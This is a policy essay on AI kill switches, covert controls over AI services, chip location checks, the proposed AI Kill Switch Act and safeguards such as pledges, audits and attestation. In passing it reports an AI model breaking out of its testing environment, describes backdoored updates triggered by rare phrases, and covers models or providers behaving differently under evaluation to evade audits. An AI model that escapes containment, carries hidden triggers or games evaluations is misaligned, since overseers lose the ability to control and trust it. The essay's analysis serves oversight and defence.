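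The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to what commerce secretary Howard Lutnick called "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). DW reported that he linked the decision to Anthropic's promises to detect and address security risks and to cooperate with the government.

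By then, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding work. The company also promised to give officials earlier access to new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks and computing power for their own research. These may be good policies, but Anthropic agreed to them while the government was keeping the company's two best models off the market. Whoever can stop a product can also gain concessions that no law requires.

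The government had ordered a selective cut-off, which became a total one only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. American customers therefore lost the models too, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

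Next time it may be easier to cut off only foreigners. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's advice to clients, recommends that AI developers and their customers consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would have spared Americans the disruption in June. They would also make a similar order easier to issue and leave fewer influential people with a reason to object. Volokh's street cameras example involves the same mechanism, which can operate even when everyone knows about the equipment.

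### The Pentagon's fear of a supplier's switch

The US government accused Anthropic of being able to cut off the military's access to Claude three months before it ordered the company to cut off users. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk.

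Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the official justification. He warned that the company could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. According to a government court filing quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, Anthropic might do this if it felt its "red lines" were being crossed. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael called such interference "reasonably likely".

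Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had replied that it had no kill switch and could not see how the Pentagon was using its models. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August, gives the evidence for this. Once the Pentagon or one of its contractors deploys a model, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down. The model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before approving. The military version also has a monitoring program that scores the risk of each request, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the program cannot affect the answers.

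This evidence came from Anthropic's own head of public-sector work, but the government did not rebut it. The government also changed its argument. A week after calling interference likely, Michael filed a second declaration that discussed only the risk from updates. The government later told the court that access to models already in use was "not DoW's true concern" and that it feared Anthropic would "poison" a future version.

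A poisoned update is harder to rule out than a remote switch. A developer could in principle train a model to misbehave only when it encounters a rare phrase, which ordinary tests might never include. But the court found no sign that Anthropic would do this, and noted that many suppliers of military software could try to slip unwanted functions into an update. It ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The court held that the law Hegseth had used is aimed at covert sabotage, and that Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms.

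In late August, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal and that Anthropic was still fighting a separate designation under a different law in a Washington appeals court. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that the judges there had seemed sceptical of Anthropic's case at a hearing in May. At that hearing, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, argued mainly that the Pentagon could not trust the company, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

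Michael's description would have been accurate for Anthropic's ordinary customers. In 2025 the safeguards on the commercial version of Claude blocked some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. In June Anthropic turned off two models for everyone. The difference is who runs the computers. A customer that fears that its supplier will shut off a model can insist on running it itself, as the Pentagon in effect did, but few customers have the bargaining power to get a closed model on those terms.

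### Location checks and remote disabling in AI chips

Even an organisation that runs its own models has to trust whoever made its chips. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* gives one reason for wanting control at the hardware level, which is that it would be hard for a program to resist someone who physically controls the hardware it runs on. American politicians have been more interested in preventing smuggling. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and a chip that could prove its location would be harder to divert.

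One way to check a chip's location is to measure a signal's travel time. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away by cable. A slow reply is much weaker evidence, since the network may be busy. The check shows roughly where the chip is but does not let anyone turn it off.

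The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, required location checks on export-controlled chips within six months of becoming law. As introduced, it did not require a kill switch, but it did require the government to study further measures, including ways to modify how illegally acquired chips work. A Chinese buyer could reasonably see the location checks as a step towards such modifications.

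On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia, the American company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features and claims by unnamed American experts that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was already mature. It asked Nvidia to explain the alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and to provide supporting documents. Its public notice contained no technical evidence that the H20 had a tracking or remote-shutdown function.

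David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, wrote in a blog post on 5 August that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He argued that any such control would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. He also rejected a popular comparison with the feature that lets people find or erase a lost phone, because the phone's owner controls that feature.

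Reber's post is good evidence of Nvidia's policy, but it cannot prove that a particular chip is free of hidden controls, because buyers cannot inspect everything in its circuits and built-in software. The Chinese regulator had no better way to prove its suspicion. Both sides also had other motives, since China wanted its companies to rely less on American chips and Nvidia wanted to keep selling there. Congress had added to the suspicion by discussing chip controls in public, though open debate is still better than adding them in secret.

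In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had developed optional software that could show which country its chips were operating in. This is consistent with Reber's position, because customers know about the software and can decline it. A smuggler would decline it, so it does little to enforce export controls unless a law makes it compulsory. A compulsory check could still be disclosed to customers, and it would not have to include a way to disable the chips.

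### Why have a stop at all?

The best argument for a kill switch is the risk from the AI system itself, more than from its users. Companies increasingly let models act for hours without supervision, and nobody can guarantee that a model will do only what its developers intended. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that an OpenAI model had broken out of its testing environment the week before two members of Congress proposed requiring a kill switch. An operator who has to work out how to disconnect a misbehaving system during an emergency may act too late, so the means of stopping it has to exist beforehand.

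A shutdown mechanism also has to work on a system that might resist it. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models that ranks human control above finishing a task. According to THE Journal, the draft requires models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so it is only evidence of how the company wants its models to behave.

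Other proposals would let governments act earlier. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Amodei proposed letting the US government block risky training, although he opposes a general pause. In a June essay quoted by Rozenshtein, he had argued for a power to block the release of dangerous models, with protection "against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Blocking a training run affects a company before its new model has any users, so it does not require a means of controlling individual customers.

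Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, told Canadian members of parliament that building an off-switch does not mean using it. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, Bourgon described the off-switch as the technical, institutional and legal ability to stop advancing AI if countries agree to. Governments have good reason to prepare this ability, because they cannot negotiate a halt that they have no way to carry out or verify. But once the ability exists, somebody might use it later, which is also the concern behind the argument against covert control.

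### Does the argument against covert control apply to an open stop?

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, is a useful test because it would create a shutdown power openly and by law. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. It would require companies that run large commercial AI systems to maintain the ability to shut them down. After a serious incident, such as a loss of control or an unintended action that killed at least ten people, the secretary of homeland security could order a company to use that ability. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

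Such a law would address much of the complaint about secrecy. The public would know that the capability existed. After an order, the company would have to notify affected users as far as practicable, and the secretary would have to report to Congress. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours or go to court, although asking the secretary would not suspend the order. None of these protections applied in June. The Amazon jailbreak probably would not have justified an order under the bill, because researchers found it in testing and the bill's definition of an incident excludes structured testing. But the bill would not repeal export law, so Commerce could send another private letter.

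Publicity does less to prevent a power from being reused for other purposes. The Pentagon dispute is the best evidence that an American government may use a security power against a company for reasons other than security. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism of the government. The court also recorded that, days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. No court has made a similar finding about the June order, and Sacks denied that it was connected to the dispute. Hegseth nevertheless celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company.

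An openly disclosed shutdown mechanism can also attract intruders. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposed the bill on security grounds. An intruder who triggered a full stop would reveal the intrusion immediately, and the company could restore the service, so the title overstates the danger. But a hospital or power company that depended on the model might suffer serious harm before then. The bill requires the secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and suggests moving essential work to a backup system or an older model.

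The bill's more difficult requirements go beyond a full shutdown. Companies would have to be able to suspend any account, user or "use pattern" that they or the secretary identified as a risk, including for breaking the terms of service. Uber's Greyball also began as a programme against terms-of-service violations. The secretary would also have to consider requiring companies to be able to slow a system down, alter users' access or disable one of the system's capabilities.

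These graduated measures are sensible because slowing one dangerous account does far less damage than turning off a service that millions of people use. But they are also the ones a company or an official could most easily aim at particular people without anyone else noticing. The bill's duty to notify users applies after an emergency order but not when a company uses the same controls on its own initiative. A law meant to provide for open shutdowns could therefore also require companies to maintain much of what they would need for covert ones.

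## Rules that could keep such a capability in check

If companies keep selective controls, by choice or because a law like the AI Kill Switch Act requires it, other rules are needed to prevent misuse. The available remedies weaken different parts of the argument against covert controls, and each depends on the public trusting someone.

| Remedy | What it mainly weakens | Whom the public has to trust |
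|---|---|---|
| Not building, or dismantling | Cheap reuse and capture | The company, to delete every copy |
| Notice at the point of use | Secrecy | The company, to show the notice every time |
| Public pledge | Pressure to reuse | Managers, to keep it when it becomes expensive |
| System spec | Secrecy | The company, to list every layer |
| Joint approval and permanent records | Reuse by one insider, and capture | The approvers and whoever holds the records |
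| Protection for staff who report breaches | Secrecy | Regulators and courts |
| Outside audits and technical checks | Secrecy and capture | Auditors and chip makers |
| Limits in law | Pressure to reuse | Legislators and courts, including future ones |

### Leaving it unbuilt, or taking it apart

A company that never builds a hidden control has nothing for a manager to repurpose or a spy to take over, but it gives up whatever good the intended use would have done. An AI company can follow this rule only in part, because it needs classifiers and system prompts for ordinary work. But it can keep those controls from being selective and covert by leaving out any setting that applies a change to a named account and any way to change an answer without triggering a notice.

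Dismantling the capability is second best. Anthropic, for example, could delete any code, steering vectors and extra weights it made for June's hidden limits and keep the classifiers, but its engineers would still remember which prototypes failed. Copies may also survive in backups, and an auditor who watches the deletion can't prove that nobody kept one. To judge how much the deletion achieved, the company could ask engineers who had not worked on the tool how long they would need to rebuild it. If they estimate a week, the deletion achieved very little.

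### Notice at the point of use

Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes a fairly complete form of visible fallback for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, in which users see a notice of each switch and a label on the answer. The classifiers that trigger a switch check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can cause one. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case the conversation pauses instead.

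Notices make probing easier. Anthropic partly addresses this by billing customers for requests that its biology, distillation and frontier AI classifiers stop before Claude has written anything, in order "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". It chose these categories because they had the lowest false positive rates. Honest customers are still charged when these classifiers block their requests by mistake, and a well-funded attacker can budget for the charge.

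Anthropic promises that "all fallbacks are transparent", which applies only to switches to another model. A company could keep this promise while adding a hidden instruction or a steering vector to the same model. A good notice rule would therefore cover any change in treatment and the reason for it. Anthropic is refining its classifiers partly by "factoring in a range of account trust signals", so two customers who send the same request may be treated differently. A customer can learn from the notice that the model switched, but not whether the account's history was a factor.

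OpenAI took a weaker approach in September 2025, when it began testing safety routing, which could move a sensitive or emotional ChatGPT message to a different model. Nick Turley, who led ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked". Few people ask unless they already suspect a switch. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that users could not turn the routing off and that it was not particularly clear when a switch happened. OpenAI has since added notices to Codex.

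Asking the model works only for facts that the surrounding software gives it, such as its name. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) examined whether models can tell when researchers have steered them by changing their internal states. In one test, a model has to identify which of three things occurred: a manipulation of the text, an intervention on its "thoughts" or no intervention. The paper found no evidence that models' reports track such internal changes. If a user asks a steered model whether anyone is steering it, the answer is therefore weak evidence.

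Google has publicly disclosed a control that it may use without notice. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes "real-time proactive defenses that can degrade student model performance". A student model is one that someone trains on Gemini's answers. In one campaign, attackers sent more than 100,000 prompts to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, and Google recognised the attack as it happened. Google's description does not specify whether the defences alter the answers themselves, whether honest customers ever receive altered answers, or whether Google notifies anyone.

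### Pledges and system specs

Forethought proposes that AI companies promise not to use undisclosed interventions that degrade or alter answers under certain conditions. A company could still train its model to refuse some requests or switch models openly. Forethought also wants disclosures to be prominent, because a company could otherwise keep the pledge by disclosing an intervention in a sentence deep in a technical document, as Anthropic did in June. Employees who reported a breach could then cite a public promise.

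A pledge places little burden on a company until the company wants to break it. The pledge would rule out hidden defences against model copying unless the company disclosed them prominently, and Google might reasonably refuse to sign on those terms. But a manager who gets an informal request from an official can cite the pledge and decline. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can also act against deceptive business practices, so a false promise to customers carries some legal risk.

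Secret orders, such as Britain's technical capability notices, are harder to guard against. One possible defence is for the company to publish the pledge with a date and renew it every three months. If it stops, readers may suspect a secret order. Internet companies have used such statements, known as warrant canaries, but a court might treat a deliberate silence as a disclosure, and the company might lie and keep renewing a false pledge.

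Forethought's second proposal deals with the gap between a model and the service around it. A company could declare that its published standards for the model apply equally to every deployment. If Anthropic had done this, June's hidden limits would clearly have broken its rule against secret sandbagging. A company could instead publish a system spec describing how the whole service behaves.

A useful system spec would cover each layer of the service: hidden instructions, classifiers, routing, steering, extra weights and output filters. For each one, it would list which subjects trigger a change, how the answer changes, whether the user is notified, who can alter the rule, and whether staff can apply it to a single account. The company could leave out thresholds and phrases that would help an attacker. The main risk is vagueness, since a sentence like "we may adjust responses for safety" would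 permit almost anything.

Forethought admits that such pledges offer only "rather weak" protection and expects outside verification to replace them. The pledges are still worth making early, because an auditor needs a precise promise to check.

### Joint approval and permanent records

In "AI Integrity", Banerjee and Aarne recommend that a company require several people to authorise a model before it goes into service. Someone independent would then check that the model on the servers is the one they approved. The company would record who approved it, what tests they relied on and how they intended the model to behave.

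The check uses a hash that changes if anyone alters even one of the model's weights. Staff store the hash of the approved version and periodically compare it with that of the version serving customers, ideally through hardware that an intruder on the servers can't tamper with.

This would catch a swapped or retrained model, which is the main concern of "AI Integrity". It would miss most hidden controls, because a steering vector, a new system prompt or a classifier rule leaves the original weights unchanged. The approved package therefore has to include every component that can affect an answer. As a step toward this, Banerjee and Aarne propose that providers also prove to users which system prompt they are getting.

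The records also need protection from tampering. Each new entry can contain a hash of the previous one, so editing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. If an outside body receives the latest hash every day, the company can't secretly rewrite the whole chain either. It could still leave something out, unless the servers reject any change that lacks a matching entry. In May 2025, someone bypassed xAI's review process and rewrote Grok's instructions.

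A second approver helps less if they tend to trust the first. Suppose each approver would wrongly accept one bad change in ten. If they judge independently, both accept one bad change in a hundred. If the second copies the first approver's decision half the time, both accept about one in eighteen.

Joint approval also does little against a project that the whole management wants, such as Greyball. At least one approver should therefore answer to someone other than the managers who benefit from the change. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a division for powerful AI systems that companies use internally. It recommends tiered access for staff and two oversight bodies, a team and a board, to supervise decisions and enforce the rules. A company could use the same arrangement for its selective controls.

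Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many security measures slow engineers down a lot. They suggest that the US standards agency write voluntary standards with three levels of protection. The first would protect against criminals and insiders with up to $1 million to spend, the second against ordinary operations by intelligence agencies, and the third against a state's top-priority operation, with perhaps 1,000 people and nearly $1 billion. They would start with the first because the other two need further research. They also want government teams to practise breaking into AI companies, starting with one or two that volunteer. For now, a company that keeps a hidden control should assume that a determined foreign intelligence service could reach it.

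### Protecting staff who report breaches

Employees may be the only people who know about a hidden control, so protecting those who speak up is an easy way to make it harder to hide. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars AI developers from punishing certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. The largest developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel. But the act applies "catastrophic" only to harms on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Secretly weakening rivals' code or slanting answers about one politician would usually fall far below that threshold.

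Other laws are broader. California's general employment law protects workers who report a suspected violation of any law, and the EU extends its whistleblower rules to breaches of the AI Act. Both require the employee to have at least good reason to suspect a legal violation. An engineer who sees the company break a voluntary pledge may not know whether that qualifies. A company could remove the doubt by stating in employment contracts that staff may report a breach of the pledge to a named outside body.

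Even with strong protection, a report may come too late to prevent the harm, as it did with Greyball.

### How much outsiders can verify

Outsiders have become better at detecting crude substitutions. An *API-TAIL* audit of 200 requests costs less than 16 cents in service charges. Doubling the requests raised its detection rate for one difficult substitute from 33% to 62%, but the substitute that was never detected with 200 requests also went undetected with 400.

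Some newer tests identify a model by its actions instead of its text. A model working as an agent often has several tools that would do the same job, and different models tend to choose differently. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identifies a model from these choices. Its test detected the substitution of one model for another in all 630 pairs evaluated. When honest providers had added their own system prompt, it wrongly flagged them 7% of the time. *CertClaim* (2026) objects that changing the prompt or sampling settings may also change which tools a model chooses.

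When cheating is rare, a test that wrongly flags 7% of honest providers can produce more false accusations than correct ones. If 5 of 100 providers secretly swap models and the test flags all five, it will also flag about seven honest providers. Repeating the test may not help, because an honest provider's unusual settings can trigger the same false alarm each time.

Closed models such as Claude remain harder to check, because usually only the provider under suspicion can supply a copy for comparison. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that outside auditors typically see only the ordinary user interface and have no access to internal logs. A dishonest provider may also recognise the auditor. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) cites work in which providers escaped detection, partly by behaving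 properly on known benchmarks.

*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) compares AI models that behave differently under evaluation with Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognised laboratory tests and reduced emissions only while they lasted. Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. Auditors could do the equivalent for AI by testing models through ordinary accounts that the provider cannot link to them. Ferrara suggests changing one feature at a time, such as the user's apparent identity, and looking for an abrupt change in the model's behaviour.

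If many customers agreed to send the same test questions from their own accounts, an auditor could look for accounts that got consistently worse answers. A provider that had aimed a covert control at those customers could not easily exempt the test questions from it. But the test would miss a control aimed at anyone who hadn't joined, and could easily miss a small effect.

Such a panel still could not show which part of the service caused the difference. Camargo concludes that identifying the cause takes more than the answers, such as privileged access, monitoring inside the system or attestation. Attestation is proof of what software a server is running. A chip hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash with a key that the chip maker built in. The user's device then compares the hash with a published list. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute, which runs some of its AI features,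 along these lines in 2024. An iPhone sends its request only to servers whose software appears in a public log, and researchers can inspect that software.

Attestation moves trust to the chip maker and to whoever reads the code behind the published hash. It also takes engineering time, because the provider has to publish every update. It can reveal a steering vector or a secret routing rule only if it is in the measured package and someone understands what it does. It can't rule out a bias the model learned in training. A provider that wants to keep its weights and code private could show them to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, but the public would then rely on the auditor's independence.

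At present, outsiders can often catch a provider that replaces a well-known open model with a cheaper one, but they cannot verify a closed-model provider's general promise that it never secretly changes the model's answers. The next improvement has to come from inside access, because refining outside tests further will not solve the problem Camargo describes.

### What current laws require

The EU's AI Act comes closest to providing that access. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it to regulators on request. For the most powerful models, they must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and, where applicable, describe how the system's software components fit together. A hidden classifier or steering system could well belong in that description. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents,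 appoint independent experts and request access to a model, including its source code. It can also restrict a model's sale and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also signed a voluntary EU code of practice. Under its safety chapter, they report to the Commission each model's intended behavior, the subjects it should refuse, and its system prompt. This is a partial system spec, but customers don't necessarily see it.

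None of these duties clearly requires a company to tell a user that it has weakened an answer. The AI Act bans manipulative systems only if they materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A system that secretly writes poor code might not meet that test. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) points out that enforcing the ban also requires reliable ways to detect manipulation. The Commission's power to inspect AI models is therefore more useful against hidden controls than the ban is, if officials know what to look for.

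American state laws require less. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report on each new frontier model, and it prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has similar aims and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither law contains a general ban on secretly altering answers.

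### Laws that fix purposes, end powers or block orders

A more direct rule could follow vehicle-emissions law. In the United States, carmakers must tell regulators about each device that changes how the emissions controls work, and justify it. Volkswagen's software was illegal partly because the company had not disclosed it. An AI provider could be required to file a confidential list of every intervention that applies only to certain users or requests. Any unlisted intervention would be illegal whatever its purpose, so officials would not have to prove a bad motive. The list would attract intruders, so the regulator would have to protect it.

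Ferrara argues for applying the legal term "defeat device" to AI, along with strict liability and a right for third parties to sue. His definition excludes safety filters that refuse openly, because they conceal nothing. It would need adapting to cover June's hidden limits, because it requires a model to look better in an evaluation than in ordinary use. Those limits reacted to a subject, and would have reacted the same way in an evaluation on that subject.

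Exceptions need tight wording. European law lets carmakers switch off emissions controls when this is necessary to protect the engine. Some carmakers used this exception to reduce the controls in ordinary cool weather, until the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that it could not cover a device that would operate for most of the year. Developers could interpret an exception for "safety" in an AI law just as broadly.

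Legislators can also limit a capability to named purposes, as Singapore eventually did for its contact-tracing data, or give it an end date. Existing tools are usually easier to keep than to remove, but an end date reverses this because supporters have to win a new vote to keep the tool. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the NSA had once used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, lapsed in March 2020 when Congress failed to renew it, though investigations already under way could continue to use it. More often, legislators renew such powers, and the votes become routine.

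A law against compelled reuse would weaken the pressure most directly, but it is easy to draft badly. A 2018 Australian law bars officials from forcing a company to build a "systemic weakness" into its products, but the term excludes a weakness introduced selectively into technology connected with a particular person. An AI law with the same wording would therefore not cover a hidden control aimed at one account, which is the most worrying case. A better rule would prohibit orders to alter what a model tells a person without that person's knowledge. Even this rule would bind only the government that adopted it, and a later parliament could repeal it.

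### A worked design for a narrow limit

A provider may want to stop its best model from helping people make a virus more dangerous, but fear that attackers will probe the limit. The least risky arrangement then starts with a visible fallback, like the one for biology in Fable 5. Anthropic accepts that this fallback burdens legitimate users because misuse could be catastrophic. The notice gives the general category, "biology", but not the phrase or score that caused the switch.

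The same default limit applies to everyone. Verified laboratories can apply for fewer restrictions, but staff have no setting that makes the limit stricter for a named customer. The provider also does not build any way to weaken an answer without telling the user.

To slow down probing, a member of staff reviews any account with three flagged requests in a month, and the account holder gets a message about the review. Suppose an honest biologist sends 500 requests a month and the classifier wrongly flags one in a thousand. If the mistakes are independent, about 1.4% of such biologists will reach three flags in a month. The real number would be higher, because somebody who studies one virus will keep asking similar questions.

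The threshold would frustrate an amateur with one account, but an attacker with 20,000 accounts could get two flags a month on each, or 40,000 in total, without reaching three on any of them. The provider therefore also has to look for connected accounts. Anthropic linked DeepSeek's accounts through identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. If attackers still succeed, the provider should restrict the subject to verified laboratories before it considers hiding the limit. That would shut out students and independent researchers, but they would know they had been shut out and could appeal.

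Changing the list of forbidden subjects takes two approvals, one from somebody outside the product team. The servers reject any change without both signatures, and an outside auditor receives a hash of each new entry in the record of rule changes. The rule expires after six months unless the approvers renew it. The provider keeps the record permanently. It deletes customers' flagged requests after 30 days unless they are under review, because they would be valuable to a spy. It publishes the number of flags, appeals and corrected mistakes, and the auditor uses ordinary accounts to check that the notices appear.

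The provider still has a working classifier and a way to send chosen requests elsewhere. Someone could retrain the classifier on a political subject, and removing the notice might take only a few lines of code. The two approvers could agree to this, or a government could order it and forbid them to tell the auditor. The auditor's test accounts would probably reveal a change that affected everyone, but would not reveal one aimed at a single customer.
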